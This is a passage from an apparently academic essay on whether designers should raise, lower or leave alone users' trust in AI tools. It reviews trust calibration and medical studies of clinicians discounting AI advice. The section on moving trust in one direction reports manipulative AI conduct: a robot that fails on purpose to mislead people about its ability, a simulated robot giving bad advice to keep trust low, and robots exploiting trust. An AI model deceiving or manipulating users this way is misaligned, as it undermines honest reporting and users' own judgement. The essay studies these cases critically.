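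These methods reveal little about motivation, which O'Neill's examples of accountability address through rules on registering interests and declaring conflicts of interest. An interface could follow these rules by stating who set the alarm threshold and why, or which hotels have paid to appear in the results. Even a good record isn't proof. O'Neill says in her 2002 lectures that we need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and that we don't need it where we have proof. A good record leaves users less to take on trust, and on her view they decide whether to give that trust.

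### When users still refuse

The main objection is that proving a system reliable may not lead users to trust it. Everett and colleagues themselves say that a trustworthy system may not seem trustworthy, because people form impressions from small cues, often automatically. Even people's assessments of a system's accuracy vary. Studies have had mixed results on whether making a system easier to interpret increases trust in it. People also quickly lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, especially on a task they consider easy. An honest record of a system's performance includes its mistakes, so it could leave users with less trust than the system deserves.

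One reply is that most existing evidence is badly presented, and that designers should make it usable before concluding that evidence doesn't work. O'Neill gives the example of a consent form. A patient signs pages she can't understand, which protects the doctor from liability but gives her no better reason to trust him. A simpler, honest account would do more for trust, but it might not meet the legal standard. O'Neill distinguishes two purposes of accountability, to give institutions an incentive to behave well and to help the public decide whom to trust. One document often can't serve both. A long technical report on an AI tool may meet a regulator's needs but be useless to a nurse with two minutes to spare.

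Simplifying the evidence can make it misleading. School league tables are easy to read, but O'Neill notes that a ranking by exam passes treats a pass in one subject as equal to a pass in any other. A single accuracy figure has the same weakness, because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each. Publishing a figure also gives people an incentive to improve the figure instead of the work. O'Neill points out that if hospitals can cut waiting lists faster by concentrating on certain procedures, they have a reason to do so whatever the medical priorities. A vendor whose tool displays its accuracy would likewise have a reason to make the tool decline difficult cases, which may be the ones where doctors most need help.

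Users also have to be able to check the evidence, or it is only another claim by the vendor. Most of them can't audit software, so they depend on someone who can. Everett and colleagues warn that developers could misuse certification labels to create trust that their systems don't deserve. O'Neill asks whether the auditors are trustworthy, and she thinks the old question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. Independent auditors who publish their methods and sometimes fail a product would help, but someone has to pay for them.

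Stronger accountability may not increase trust either. O'Neill observes that polls in Britain and elsewhere found that trust fell over the same decades in which institutions became more accountable. She partly blames accountability systems that gave the public nothing it could use. But she doubts that polls are good evidence of how much people trust, since many who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. The polls therefore can't show that accountability failed, but they give designers little reason to expect that publishing more information will increase users' trust.

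The other reply is to accept that some people will refuse to trust even a reliable system. O'Neill's argument implies that if trust is the user's to give, she must be able to withhold it. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that some reasons for distrust remain even when a system meets every requirement, and that design alone cannot remove them. For instance, an employee may believe that a scheduling tool is accurate and still object to how her employer uses it. A designer who made her more comfortable with the tool would hide a legitimate complaint.

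Waiting for evidence before relying on a tool can cause or prevent errors, depending on how often the tool is right. Suppose a clinic has 20 yes-or-no disagreements with a tool each month and wants 300 before it decides how far to follow it. That takes 15 months. In the meantime, its doctors follow 40% of the tool's advice, good and bad alike. If the tool is right in 70% of disagreements, they make 72 more errors than if they had always followed it. If it is right in only 40%, they make 36 fewer. The clinic doesn't know at the start which case applies. Strong evidence from similar clinics that the tool is reliable makes the first case more likely, and a long wait is then hard to defend.

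When a radiologist refuses to trust a reliable tool, her patients bear the loss, but the hospital can act on their behalf without trying to raise her trust. It could require her to take a second look whenever the tool marks a type of lesion that it has identified reliably at that hospital. She can see the rule, argue against it and ask for the figures behind it, and she can follow it while still distrusting the tool.

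## The view that trust should be moved up or down to match reliability

A hospital that requires a radiologist to take a second look at certain marks changes what she does without trying to change how much she trusts the software. On a third view, designers may also act on her trust, provided they apply the same standard in both directions. They may raise it if she trusts the software less than its reliability deserves, and they must lower it if she trusts the software more. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, criticise this approach but call it the dominant one in research on AI-assisted decisions.

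One reason to intervene is that mistaken trust can sustain itself. Lee and See point out that an operator who distrusts an automatic controller doesn't switch it on, so she never sees it work, while an operator who trusts it highly checks it less often and may miss its faults. They also cite findings that a system's worst behaviour has a large effect on trust, and that early failures keep trust low even after reliability improves. An honest accuracy record may therefore correct trust slowly or not at all.

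### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. "Resolution" is how far trust changes when capability changes. If an update cuts the share of the software's marks that are correct from 90% to 60%, and a radiologist's trust falls only from 80 to 75 out of 100, her trust has poor resolution. "Specificity" is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A radiologist whose trust is highly specific might trust the software on masses but not on calcifications, and trust it less on a day when the scanner is faulty.

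Good calibration on average can hide poor specificity. Suppose the software is right about 95% of the masses it marks and 45% of the calcifications, and marks equal numbers of each, so it is right 70% of the time overall. A radiologist who gives every mark 70% trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but she trusts the mass marks too little and the calcification marks too much. A designer who looked only at her overall trust would find nothing to correct.

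People can learn to trust one automated component less than another. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Operators kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, and a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one. Telling users exactly where a system fails may therefore reduce their trust less than vendors fear.

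Lee and See's first recommendation is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also advise designers to show the system's past performance and how it varied with the situation, reveal intermediate results, explain what the system is for, and train operators in its expected reliability. They add that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better than a complex one because people can understand when to rely on it.

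Someone who wants designers to prove reliability and leave trust to the user could accept all of this. But Lee and See are also open to influencing trust through the style of the display. They cite an experiment in which brighter symbols for more reliable sources led people to give those sources more weight, and they suggest that making a voice more or less synthetic might calibrate trust similarly. A robotic voice is not normally evidence about a mammogram, but it becomes evidence if the designer makes it more robotic whenever the system is less reliable and users learn what the change means.

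### An assistant that responds to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an assistant that changes what it displays according to how much the user trusts it. Participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and a confidence figure, gave a final answer and learned the correct answer. They also rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and this rating determined what they saw with the AI's next answer.

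Laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy.

Without any intervention, trust strongly predicted behaviour. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

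When a user's trust rating was below 5, the adaptive assistant added a short explanation supporting its answer. When the rating was above 8, it added a counter-explanation giving one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. The table shows the results for problems on which the user and the AI initially disagreed and the user's rating was below 5 or above 8. The ranges in the table cover laypeople with a well-calibrated AI, laypeople with an overconfident AI, and doctors.

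| Trust rating | Addition to the AI's answer | Underreliance or overreliance | Total inappropriate reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Supporting explanation | Underreliance fell 13–31% | Fell 9–38% | Rose 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Counter-explanation | Overreliance fell 10–23% | Fell 19–36% | Rose 8–20% |

In another experiment with the well-calibrated AI, using both kinds of explanation produced the best overall accuracy for laypeople and doctors. Timing also mattered, because doctors who saw supporting explanations with every answer became less accurate. Among laypeople, a forced ten-second pause reduced overreliance when trust was high. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message shown when trust was low did not help.

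The researchers then replaced the simulated AI with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The adaptive version cut underreliance at low trust from 65% to 44%, and overreliance at high trust from 56% to 42%. Total inappropriate reliance, the sum of the two error rates across both ranges, fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. This means users became more selective, because the total would have stayed the same if they had become equally more willing to follow right and wrong advice. They followed right advice 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice in the ordinary version, and 31.8 points more often in the adaptive version.

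The samples were small. When Srinivasan and Thomason averaged the results for each user, most comparisons at low or high trust had fewer than ten users per condition. The experiments measured decisions, so they don't establish that anyone's trust moved closer to the AI's reliability.

The assistant did not take its own reliability into account when it chose what to display. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time and doctors working alone were right 74% of the time, so a doctor who rated it 4 out of 10 was not obviously mistaken. Low ratings were most common with the overconfident AI, which was right 64% of the time, compared with 67% for laypeople working alone. These users had good reason for doubt, and the assistant responded with more arguments for its answers. Their decisions improved more than anyone else's, but the assistant was still encouraging trust in the AI that least deserved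 it. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be harmless when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and suggest that future systems compare trust with trustworthiness.

The supporting explanations raise a related problem, because the researchers had a language model write a convincing case for every possible answer, right or wrong. A doubtful doctor therefore saw a persuasive argument for the AI's diagnosis even when that diagnosis was wrong. This could still help her if arguments for wrong answers were visibly weaker. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that the features people trust in an explanation differ from those that predict a correct answer.

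### Whether matched trust improves decisions

It isn't obvious what matching reliance to reliability means. If a tool is right in 70% of its disagreements with a user, and she can't tell its good advice from its bad, her best policy is to follow all of it. If a designer got her to follow only 70% of the advice, her accuracy in those cases would fall from 70% to 58%. To do better than 70%, she needs information about which answers to doubt.

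*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) and *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) both describe earlier research in which confidence figures shown beside an AI's answers helped people calibrate their trust but did not by themselves improve the decisions people made with the AI. This may be because the AI is often unsure about the same cases as the user, who then has nothing better to rely on. Other attempts to improve reliance have also had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies and counts seven with positive effects on appropriate reliance, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect.

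Calibrated trust can even reduce accuracy. In a model by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a person and an AI each hold several pieces of evidence, some of which are the same. If both have picked up the same shadow on a scan, the AI's opinion partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. A person who ignores this overlap combines the evidence as follows:

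combined evidence = own evidence + *β* × AI's evidence

Here *β* is her trust, and a value of 1 means she gives the AI's evidence full weight. She counts the shadow twice. Let *λ* be the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. If *λ* is greater than 1 − *β*/2, a sufficiently weak AI will make her less accurate than she would be alone. At full trust this can happen when more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, but at half trust the overlap must exceed three quarters.

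For example, suppose a user is right 76.0% of the time alone, and an AI has 70% as much evidence as she does, nine tenths of it shared with her. By the model's formulas, full trust in the AI makes her right 75.8% of the time, and half trust makes her right 76.1% of the time. The differences are tiny, but they show that raising trust to the supposedly correct level can do harm if people make other mistakes in using advice.

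Kong and colleagues also analysed data from people who answered questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. There was little overlap in this case, and people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The team replaced people's final choices with a rule that picked the answer more likely to be correct, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for people, and accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, apparently because people could judge the model's reasoning, which the rule didn't take into account. Kong and colleagues conclude that designers should raise trust only where the AI is strong.

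Accuracy and honesty can also conflict. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes research from 2022 in which presenting an AI as more confident than it was improved people's final decisions. A designer who cared only about accuracy would exaggerate in such cases. Someone who thinks trust should match reliability has to object, and needs a reason other than the accuracy of the decision at hand. One reason is that users may carry their inflated trust over to tasks where the AI is worse.

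### Who sets the target

Before a designer can match trust to reliability, someone has to measure the tool's reliability where people use it. Suppose the vendor's figure is 90%, but the tool is right only 70% of the time at a particular hospital. A radiologist there who expects it to be right 70% of the time is correct. A designer relying on the vendor's figure would conclude that her trust is 20 points too low and, in good faith, try to raise it.

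Users may not notice such a mistake. Jones and colleagues found that people's reliance on chatbots tended to start high and fell only when feedback revealed errors. Participants in the *Adjust for Trust* experiments learned the right answer after every problem, but Srinivasan and Thomason say that most real settings lack immediate feedback. Without it, neither the user nor the assistant can reliably discover that the target is wrong.

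Some decisions have no accuracy figure. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool's distances, but the length of the path was only part of her problem. She might have done better to turn back or wait for the fog to clear.

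Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits well-defined problems, in which people know the options, the goals and what counts as a correct answer. When these are unclear, the AI's advice may also change what the user wants, and so the standard by which she judges the advice. Deciding whether a marked spot is cancer is fairly well defined, but deciding whether a frail patient should have surgery is much less so. A designer who set a correct level of trust for the surgery decision would be making part of that decision for the user.

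### Moving trust in one direction only

A company could raise trust where it is too low without lowering it where it is too high. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, half its users think it is right 60% of the time, and the other half think it is always right. Their average belief is correct. If the company shows the true figure only to the users who underestimate the tool, the average belief rises to 90%. Those users are better informed, but the others are as likely as before to miss the tool's mistakes. An auditor who checked only whether each message was true would not detect this problem.

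What designers reward determines whether a system that tracks trust will both raise and lower it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that cleared a table while a person watched and could step in. Its software estimated the person's trust from whether they intervened, and chose actions to maximise the team's score. The robot moved plastic bottles first and reached for a wine glass only once trust had grown. When it was likely to drop the glass, it sometimes failed with the bottles on purpose so that a person who trusted it too much would step in. The team lost nine points for a broken glass and gained three for a cleared one, so both raising and lowering trust could improve the score. But the robot lowered trust by misleading people about how well it could handle bottles.

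Rewarding trust itself creates an upward bias. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advised a person whether to wear protective gear. When the software assumed that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it advised, it gave bad advice to keep trust low. Adding a reward for gaining trust removed most of this behaviour, but sometimes reduced the team's performance when trust started low. The simulated robot could gain trust only by being right, but a chatbot has other means, such as flattery, which Jones and colleagues found was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

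A company's aims may also differ from the user's. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) uses a formal model to show that a robot designed to anticipate people's trust can exploit it to pursue its own objective more efficiently.

Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust, and say that nobody should use such modelling to manipulate people or misrepresent the AI. Their own "AI is thinking" message would break that rule, because the AI was doing no extra thinking. For now, tracking is hard to hide, since the assistant has to ask users to rate their trust. When they tried to infer trust from the course of the interaction instead, even their best method's estimates correlated only moderately with users' ratings (0.51) and were poor at identifying moments of low or high trust. Better methods would let a company track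 trust without asking.

The vendor would also have to disclose what the assistant does with the rating. A user who knows only that it models her trust can't tell whether it ever tries to lower it. The vendor could publish the levels of trust that trigger each kind of message and how often each kind appears. If the assistant often reassured doubtful users but almost never cautioned trusting ones, an auditor could then ask whether its reliability justified the difference.

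## How much harm follows when clinicians discount accurate AI advice

The argument for raising trust depends on underuse of AI doing serious harm to people other than the user. Medicine is a good place to measure that harm because researchers can check both a doctor's diagnosis and the AI's advice against an expert panel or a biopsy. Several such studies have found that clinicians give AI advice less weight than it deserves. Researchers know less about how many errors this causes, and even less about how many patients it harms.

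### An experiment with 227 radiologists

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, with both, or with neither. For each patient, they used a slider to report the probability of each medical condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two findings: airspace opacity, in which something other than air fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

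The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gives a probability for each condition and does not use the clinical history. About 85% of the time, it assigned a higher probability to a patient with a condition than to one without it. By that measure, it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own report would have reached 88%.

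On average, seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate, although it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought their reports 4% closer to the correct diagnosis. The AI's advice had no average benefit because its gains and losses cancelled out. It improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced accuracy when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure themselves, but made those who had confidently ruled out a condition less accurate.

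A low opinion of the AI does not seem to explain this result. Before the experiment, the researchers gave the radiologists the AI's performance figures and 50 example cases. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Carelessness is not a good explanation either, because offering a random subset of the radiologists a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

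### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own. The model uses log-odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about −0.85. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50%, and they are convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. In the model,

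reported log-odds = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × radiologist's own log-odds

The AI's evidence is positive if its output is more common among patients who have the condition than among those who don't, and negative if it is less common. A radiologist who combined everything correctly would set both *b*, the weight on the AI's evidence, and *d*, the weight on her own reading, to 1, and would count only what the AI's output added to what she already knew. The researchers compared reports from the same radiologists on the same patients with and without the AI, and estimated *b* at about 0.26 and *d* at about 0.88. They call this underweighting of the AI automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same tendency in a separate experiment, and its estimates suggest that people give an AI more weight if they believe it is more accurate. So a design that raised trust might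 well raise *b*.

The radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of an opacity at 30%, and the AI also gives 30%. Only about 15% of cases in the experiment were positive, so each reading of 30% is evidence for an opacity. If the AI has detected a different sign, the two pieces of evidence add up and the correct probability is about 51%. With the estimated weights, she would report 37%, which is too low. If the AI has detected only the same shadow, its reading adds no information and the correct probability is still 30%. She would again report 37%, which is now too high, and if she gave both readings full weight, she would report 51%.

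The typical radiologist in the experiment acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed condition, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability of the condition is above one third. An estimate of 37% rather than 30% could therefore mean that the patient has a follow-up the evidence doesn't justify instead of going home.

Underweighting could not do this damage by itself. If the AI's evidence is new, and the radiologist gives her own reading full weight (*d* = 1) but underweights the AI's advice (a low *b*), she moves in the right direction but not far enough. Whenever the advice changes her decision, giving it full weight would have changed it in the same way. She may miss out on some of the AI's help, but she ends up no worse off than without it. The proof requires *d* to be exactly 1. At the estimated 0.88, she also gives her own evidence slightly too little weight, which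 can cause mistakes in borderline cases, but the researchers consider the estimate close enough to 1 for the argument to apply.

The experiment shows how much each mistake matters. The researchers sorted cases by comparing the AI's evidence on its own with what it added to the radiologist's reading. The table shows how much AI advice changed the distance between the radiologist's reported probability and the correct diagnosis, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements. That distance averaged 22 points across the experiment. The last row is the average of the others, weighted by their share of cases.

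| AI's evidence taken on its own | Share of cases | Observed change | If combined correctly | If only underweighted | If underweighted and double-counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.3 |
| All cases | 100% | +0.2 | −7.7 | −5.4 | +0.1 |

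The model estimates in the last three columns suggest that radiologists who used the advice perfectly would have cut the distance by about a third, and that those who only underweighted it would have kept about 70% of that gain. Most of the loss appears only when double-counting is added. The split between the two errors is approximate, because the column for underweighting alone comes from a version of the model that fits the data less well, in which *b* is 0.53 rather than 0.26.

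The experiment did not vary trust, but its results suggest that a designer who raised the radiologists' trust would correct only one of their two mistakes. A higher *b* would help when the AI had found something new, but it would do more damage when the AI had repeated what the radiologist already saw. Kong and colleagues' model implies the same.

A more capable AI would not necessarily remove the problem either. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI that draw on the same limited pool of clues. As the AI picks up more of them, the share of its evidence that the person already has stays about the same. If that share is moderate, people who count those shared clues twice become less accurate with a weak AI, and only a stronger one helps them. If the share is high, they do better without the AI until it is good enough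 to decide alone. A doctor would double-count less with a tool that drew on evidence she could not see, such as patterns in thousands of other patients' records.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its prediction. If missing a diagnosis is serious enough, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly unaided. Having radiologists work with the AI would make sense in more cases if they could learn to combine the evidence properly. The researchers do not conclude that hospitals should persuade radiologists to trust the AI more, and they caution that their results may not apply to generative AI. CheXpert is also old by current standards. If today's systems outperform doctors by a wider margin, discounting their advice does more harm.

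In all these results, accuracy means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. When the researchers instead judged the radiologists and the AI against the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. Under this second standard, advice still brought no average gain, but it was no longer true that most radiologists would have done better to follow the AI. The second standard may favour the participants, who could share habits that the experts lack. Still, a designer who told these radiologists that the AI was better than most of them would be relying on the expert panel as the standard.

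### How often doctors keep a wrong diagnosis

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to look for prostate cancer in MRI scans from 75 men. Biopsies, which give a firmer answer than a panel, had confirmed clinically significant cancer in 23 of the men. The radiologists made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. They were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 69.3% of the time.

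On average, each radiologist initially disagreed with the AI on 22.6 of the 75 men and changed the diagnosis for only 4.6 of them. Overruling the AI in the other 18 cases did less harm than its frequency suggests, because the radiologist was right in about 8 of them and the AI in about 10. Following the AI in all 18 would have corrected about 10 errors and introduced about 8 new ones.

Most of those errors were false alarms. The AI found 19 of the 23 cancers, and the assisted radiologists found an average of 18.5. Among the 52 men without significant cancer, the AI correctly cleared 33 and the radiologists about 31. A typical radiologist who always followed the AI would have found 0.5 more cancers and raised about two fewer false alarms. With so few patients, the difference in cancers found could easily be due to chance. But the two false alarms could have led to unnecessary biopsies, and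 missing an extra 0.5 cancers per 75 men would mean many missed cancers if that rate held across a national health service.

The radiologists' independence also had some value. A majority vote of the eight assisted radiologists was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the AI. If all eight had trusted the AI completely, their vote would have been only as accurate as the AI. In a second round, the researchers showed the radiologists their own and the AI's accuracy figures beforehand, and showed them the AI's prediction from the start. The radiologists followed the AI slightly more often, but they were no more accurate on the cases that both rounds shared, and their majority vote did not beat the AI.

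Doctors in other specialties also tend to keep their first diagnosis. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, AAAI 2026) pooled six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals in total diagnosed knee injuries, spinal fractures, heart rhythms and gut disease. Participants recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI, and then made a final decision. In most of the studies, the researchers simulated the AI's advice to be about 80% accurate. When the advice contradicted their initial diagnosis, participants kept that diagnosis 72% of the time. The rate ranged from 87% among radiologists reading knee scans to 56% among orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays.

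AI advice improved accuracy modestly, by 2 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and by 3.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1) in the pooled analysis in its results. The paper concludes that underuse is a more common and more serious barrier than overuse, and suggests training to help some users "learn to trust more".

The paper's headline figure for appropriate reliance, 28%, is a share of all cases, including the many in which doctor and AI agreed from the start. When both were right, the case counted as appropriate reliance only if the doctor became more confident. A cardiologist who correctly read a heart tracing, saw the AI agree and remained just as sure as before therefore counted as a failure. Since the AI contradicted the doctors in only 27% of cases, the figure depends heavily on these changes in confidence, and it does not show that doctors mishandled nearly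 three quarters of the AI's advice.

The paper's figures for disagreements are more informative. Doctors who had made a wrong diagnosis and then received correct advice followed it roughly a third of the time, while those who had made a correct diagnosis and then received wrong advice followed it roughly a sixth of the time. Berger and colleagues found similar rates across ten datasets, most of them from outside medicine.

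In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) tested 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Participants looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 head scans, reading each scan once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations. Rejecting correct advice reduced their performance more than accepting wrong advice did, and they tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. Annotations reduced this underreliance and improved performance, especially in harder cases with bleeding.

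However, a finding that underreliance causes more errors than overreliance does not show that users should rely on the AI more. Suppose doctors follow a third of right advice and a sixth of wrong advice, as in the pooled studies, and disagree with the AI about 100 patients. If the AI is right about only 30 of them, the doctors make 20 errors by rejecting right advice and about 12 by accepting wrong advice. Underreliance causes more of their errors, yet they would make 70 errors instead of about 32 if they followed all the AI's advice. At these rates, underreliance causes more errors than overreliance whenever the AI is right in more than a fifth of disagreements, but following right and wrong advice more often by the same amount reduces errors only if the AI is right in more than half.

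### When clinicians follow wrong advice

In the same studies, doctors also accepted bad advice. In the prostate study, roughly one in four or five of the changes that radiologists made after seeing the AI's output was for the worse. Cabitza and colleagues call misuse minimal, but their participants still gave up a correct diagnosis about one time in six when the AI contradicted it. In the experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, doctors with high trust accepted the AI's wrong diagnoses about three times as often as other doctors did. Raising trust could therefore lead doctors to accept more bad advice, because those who now reject most of it may do so partly out of scepticism. Some explanations also make wrong advice more convincing.

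AI advice can mislead clinicians even without giving a plainly wrong diagnosis. When CheXpert gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average treated this uncertain output as a sign of disease and raised their own estimates, although correctly combining the evidence would have lowered them. Many of the radiologists would have been more accurate without seeing the output. Counting the wrong AI diagnoses that clinicians accept would miss this kind of error, because the AI had not made a diagnosis.

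Doctors can also benefit from an AI less accurate than they are. In the pooled studies, the orthopaedic specialists who looked for spinal fractures gained about 9 percentage points in accuracy from an AI that was less accurate than their own average. The size of this gain is very uncertain because it comes from only seven doctors and 12 images. They gained only because they took more good advice than bad. Relying more on all the AI's advice, good and bad alike, would have tended to reduce the gain, since anyone who followed all of it would have ended up with the AI's lower accuracy.

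### Rejected alerts in a hospital system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied several years of ordinary hospital work in one health system. Doctors in experiments, by contrast, know that their answers won't affect the patient, and they usually work with an unfamiliar tool for a few hours. The data cover 117,063 CT scans, read by 389 radiologists, of patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. Between 2019 and 2022, the health system's eight sites introduced software that looks for these clots. When it finds one, it moves the scan to the top of the reading queue and displays a bright orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious region.

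Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. This happened without a redesign meant to raise their trust, although the developer did improve the interface during this period. The radiologists may have seen what happened to the patients and learned that the flags were usually right. They may also have come to defer to the software, or worried about liability if they dismissed an alert and the patient died.

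The data do not settle which explanation is correct. When the software found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one anyway in 2% to 3% of cases, and this rate hardly changed. If they had stopped thinking for themselves altogether, they should also have stopped finding clots that the software missed. But the data would also fit if radiologists deferred only to alerts, because overruling an orange warning carries a more obvious legal risk than overruling a grey "nothing found". The most sceptical radiologists rejected about 65% of flags at first, 30% by the second year and 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that these radiologists may have deferred too much for a time and then returned to independent judgement.

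Radiologists who opened the preview for only 8% of alerts and those who opened it for 45% agreed with the software equally often, in about 81% of flagged cases. Those in between, who opened it for about a quarter of alerts, agreed in 91%. A designer therefore can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether radiologists rejected alerts without looking or looked carefully and found false alarms. A change that made everyone accept more alerts might correct radiologists who reject them without looking, but it might also mislead those who had been catching false alarms.

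The hospital records contain only the software's output and the radiologist's diagnosis. They don't show which flags were correct, so they can't establish whether radiologists were learning or deferring to the software. Among the few patients who had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting a flag, the radiologist and the software agreed on the later scan that there was a clot in 31% of cases and no clot in 65%. This suggests that many of the rejections were right, but doctors chose which patients to scan again, and clots can form or dissolve between scans.

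### Diagnostic errors and harm to patients

A wrong diagnosis does not always harm the patient. The error may make no difference to treatment, another test may correct it in time, or the disease may never have troubled the patient. But one missed clot can be fatal. Most of the studies above cannot measure harm because they used past cases, where nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data, about 5% of patients died within 30 days of a scan and 12% within a year, and these rates stayed roughly the same after the software arrived. The figures compare two periods rather than two randomly assigned groups, so other changes could have hidden any effect of radiologists accepting or rejecting the flags. Between those periods, the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, and the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly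 doubled.

Even a large benefit could be invisible in such figures. The software flagged about 10.7% of scans, so when the rejection rate fell from 30% to 12%, radiologists accepted flags on an additional 1.9% or so of all scans. More than 30% of patients with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who receive treatment. If each additional accepted flag marked a real clot that would otherwise have gone untreated, and treatment cut the risk of death by 20 percentage points, overall mortality would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points, which changes in the mix of patients could easily hide. But over the roughly 63,000 scans read after the software's introduction, that would mean about 240 lives saved, or about 80 if only a third of those flags marked real clots.

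These hypothetical figures leave out the patients who would be harmed when radiologists accept a false flag. Doctors treat pulmonary embolism with blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. If two thirds of the additional flags were false, the hospital would have exposed about 800 people to that risk for no benefit. A designer who made radiologists more willing to accept alerts would prevent some deaths from clots but cause some bleeds, and could not tell from agreement rates whether the benefit outweighed the harm.

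Many trials measure detection, which is closer to patients' interests than agreement with a panel but is not a health outcome. According to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, an analysis of 43 clinical trials concluded that AI-assisted colonoscopies find more polyps than conventional ones. Removing a polyp may prevent a cancer, but many polyps would never have become cancerous, and removing them carries a small risk. Similarly, when German radiologists diagnosed breast cancers after AI alerts, the women benefited only to the extent that earlier treatment helped them.

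Even a trial that followed patients for years might not show how much they are harmed when doctors underuse an AI tool. If researchers randomly gave the tool to some doctors and not others, the doctors who had it would probably discount its advice, as they do elsewhere. The trial would measure how much patients benefit from the tool as doctors use it, but not how much more they would benefit if doctors discounted it less. To measure that difference, researchers would have to give all the doctors the same tool, randomly assign some of them a design that made them follow its advice more often, and compare patient outcomes.

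## Whether people in general still undervalue algorithmic advice

Doctors have long training and heavy responsibilities, so other people may not share their habit of discounting AI advice. Designers could reasonably try to raise every user's trust if people in general undervalue such advice. But if only some people do, and only in some situations, the same effort would also reach users who already trust AI too much.

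### People who have watched an algorithm err

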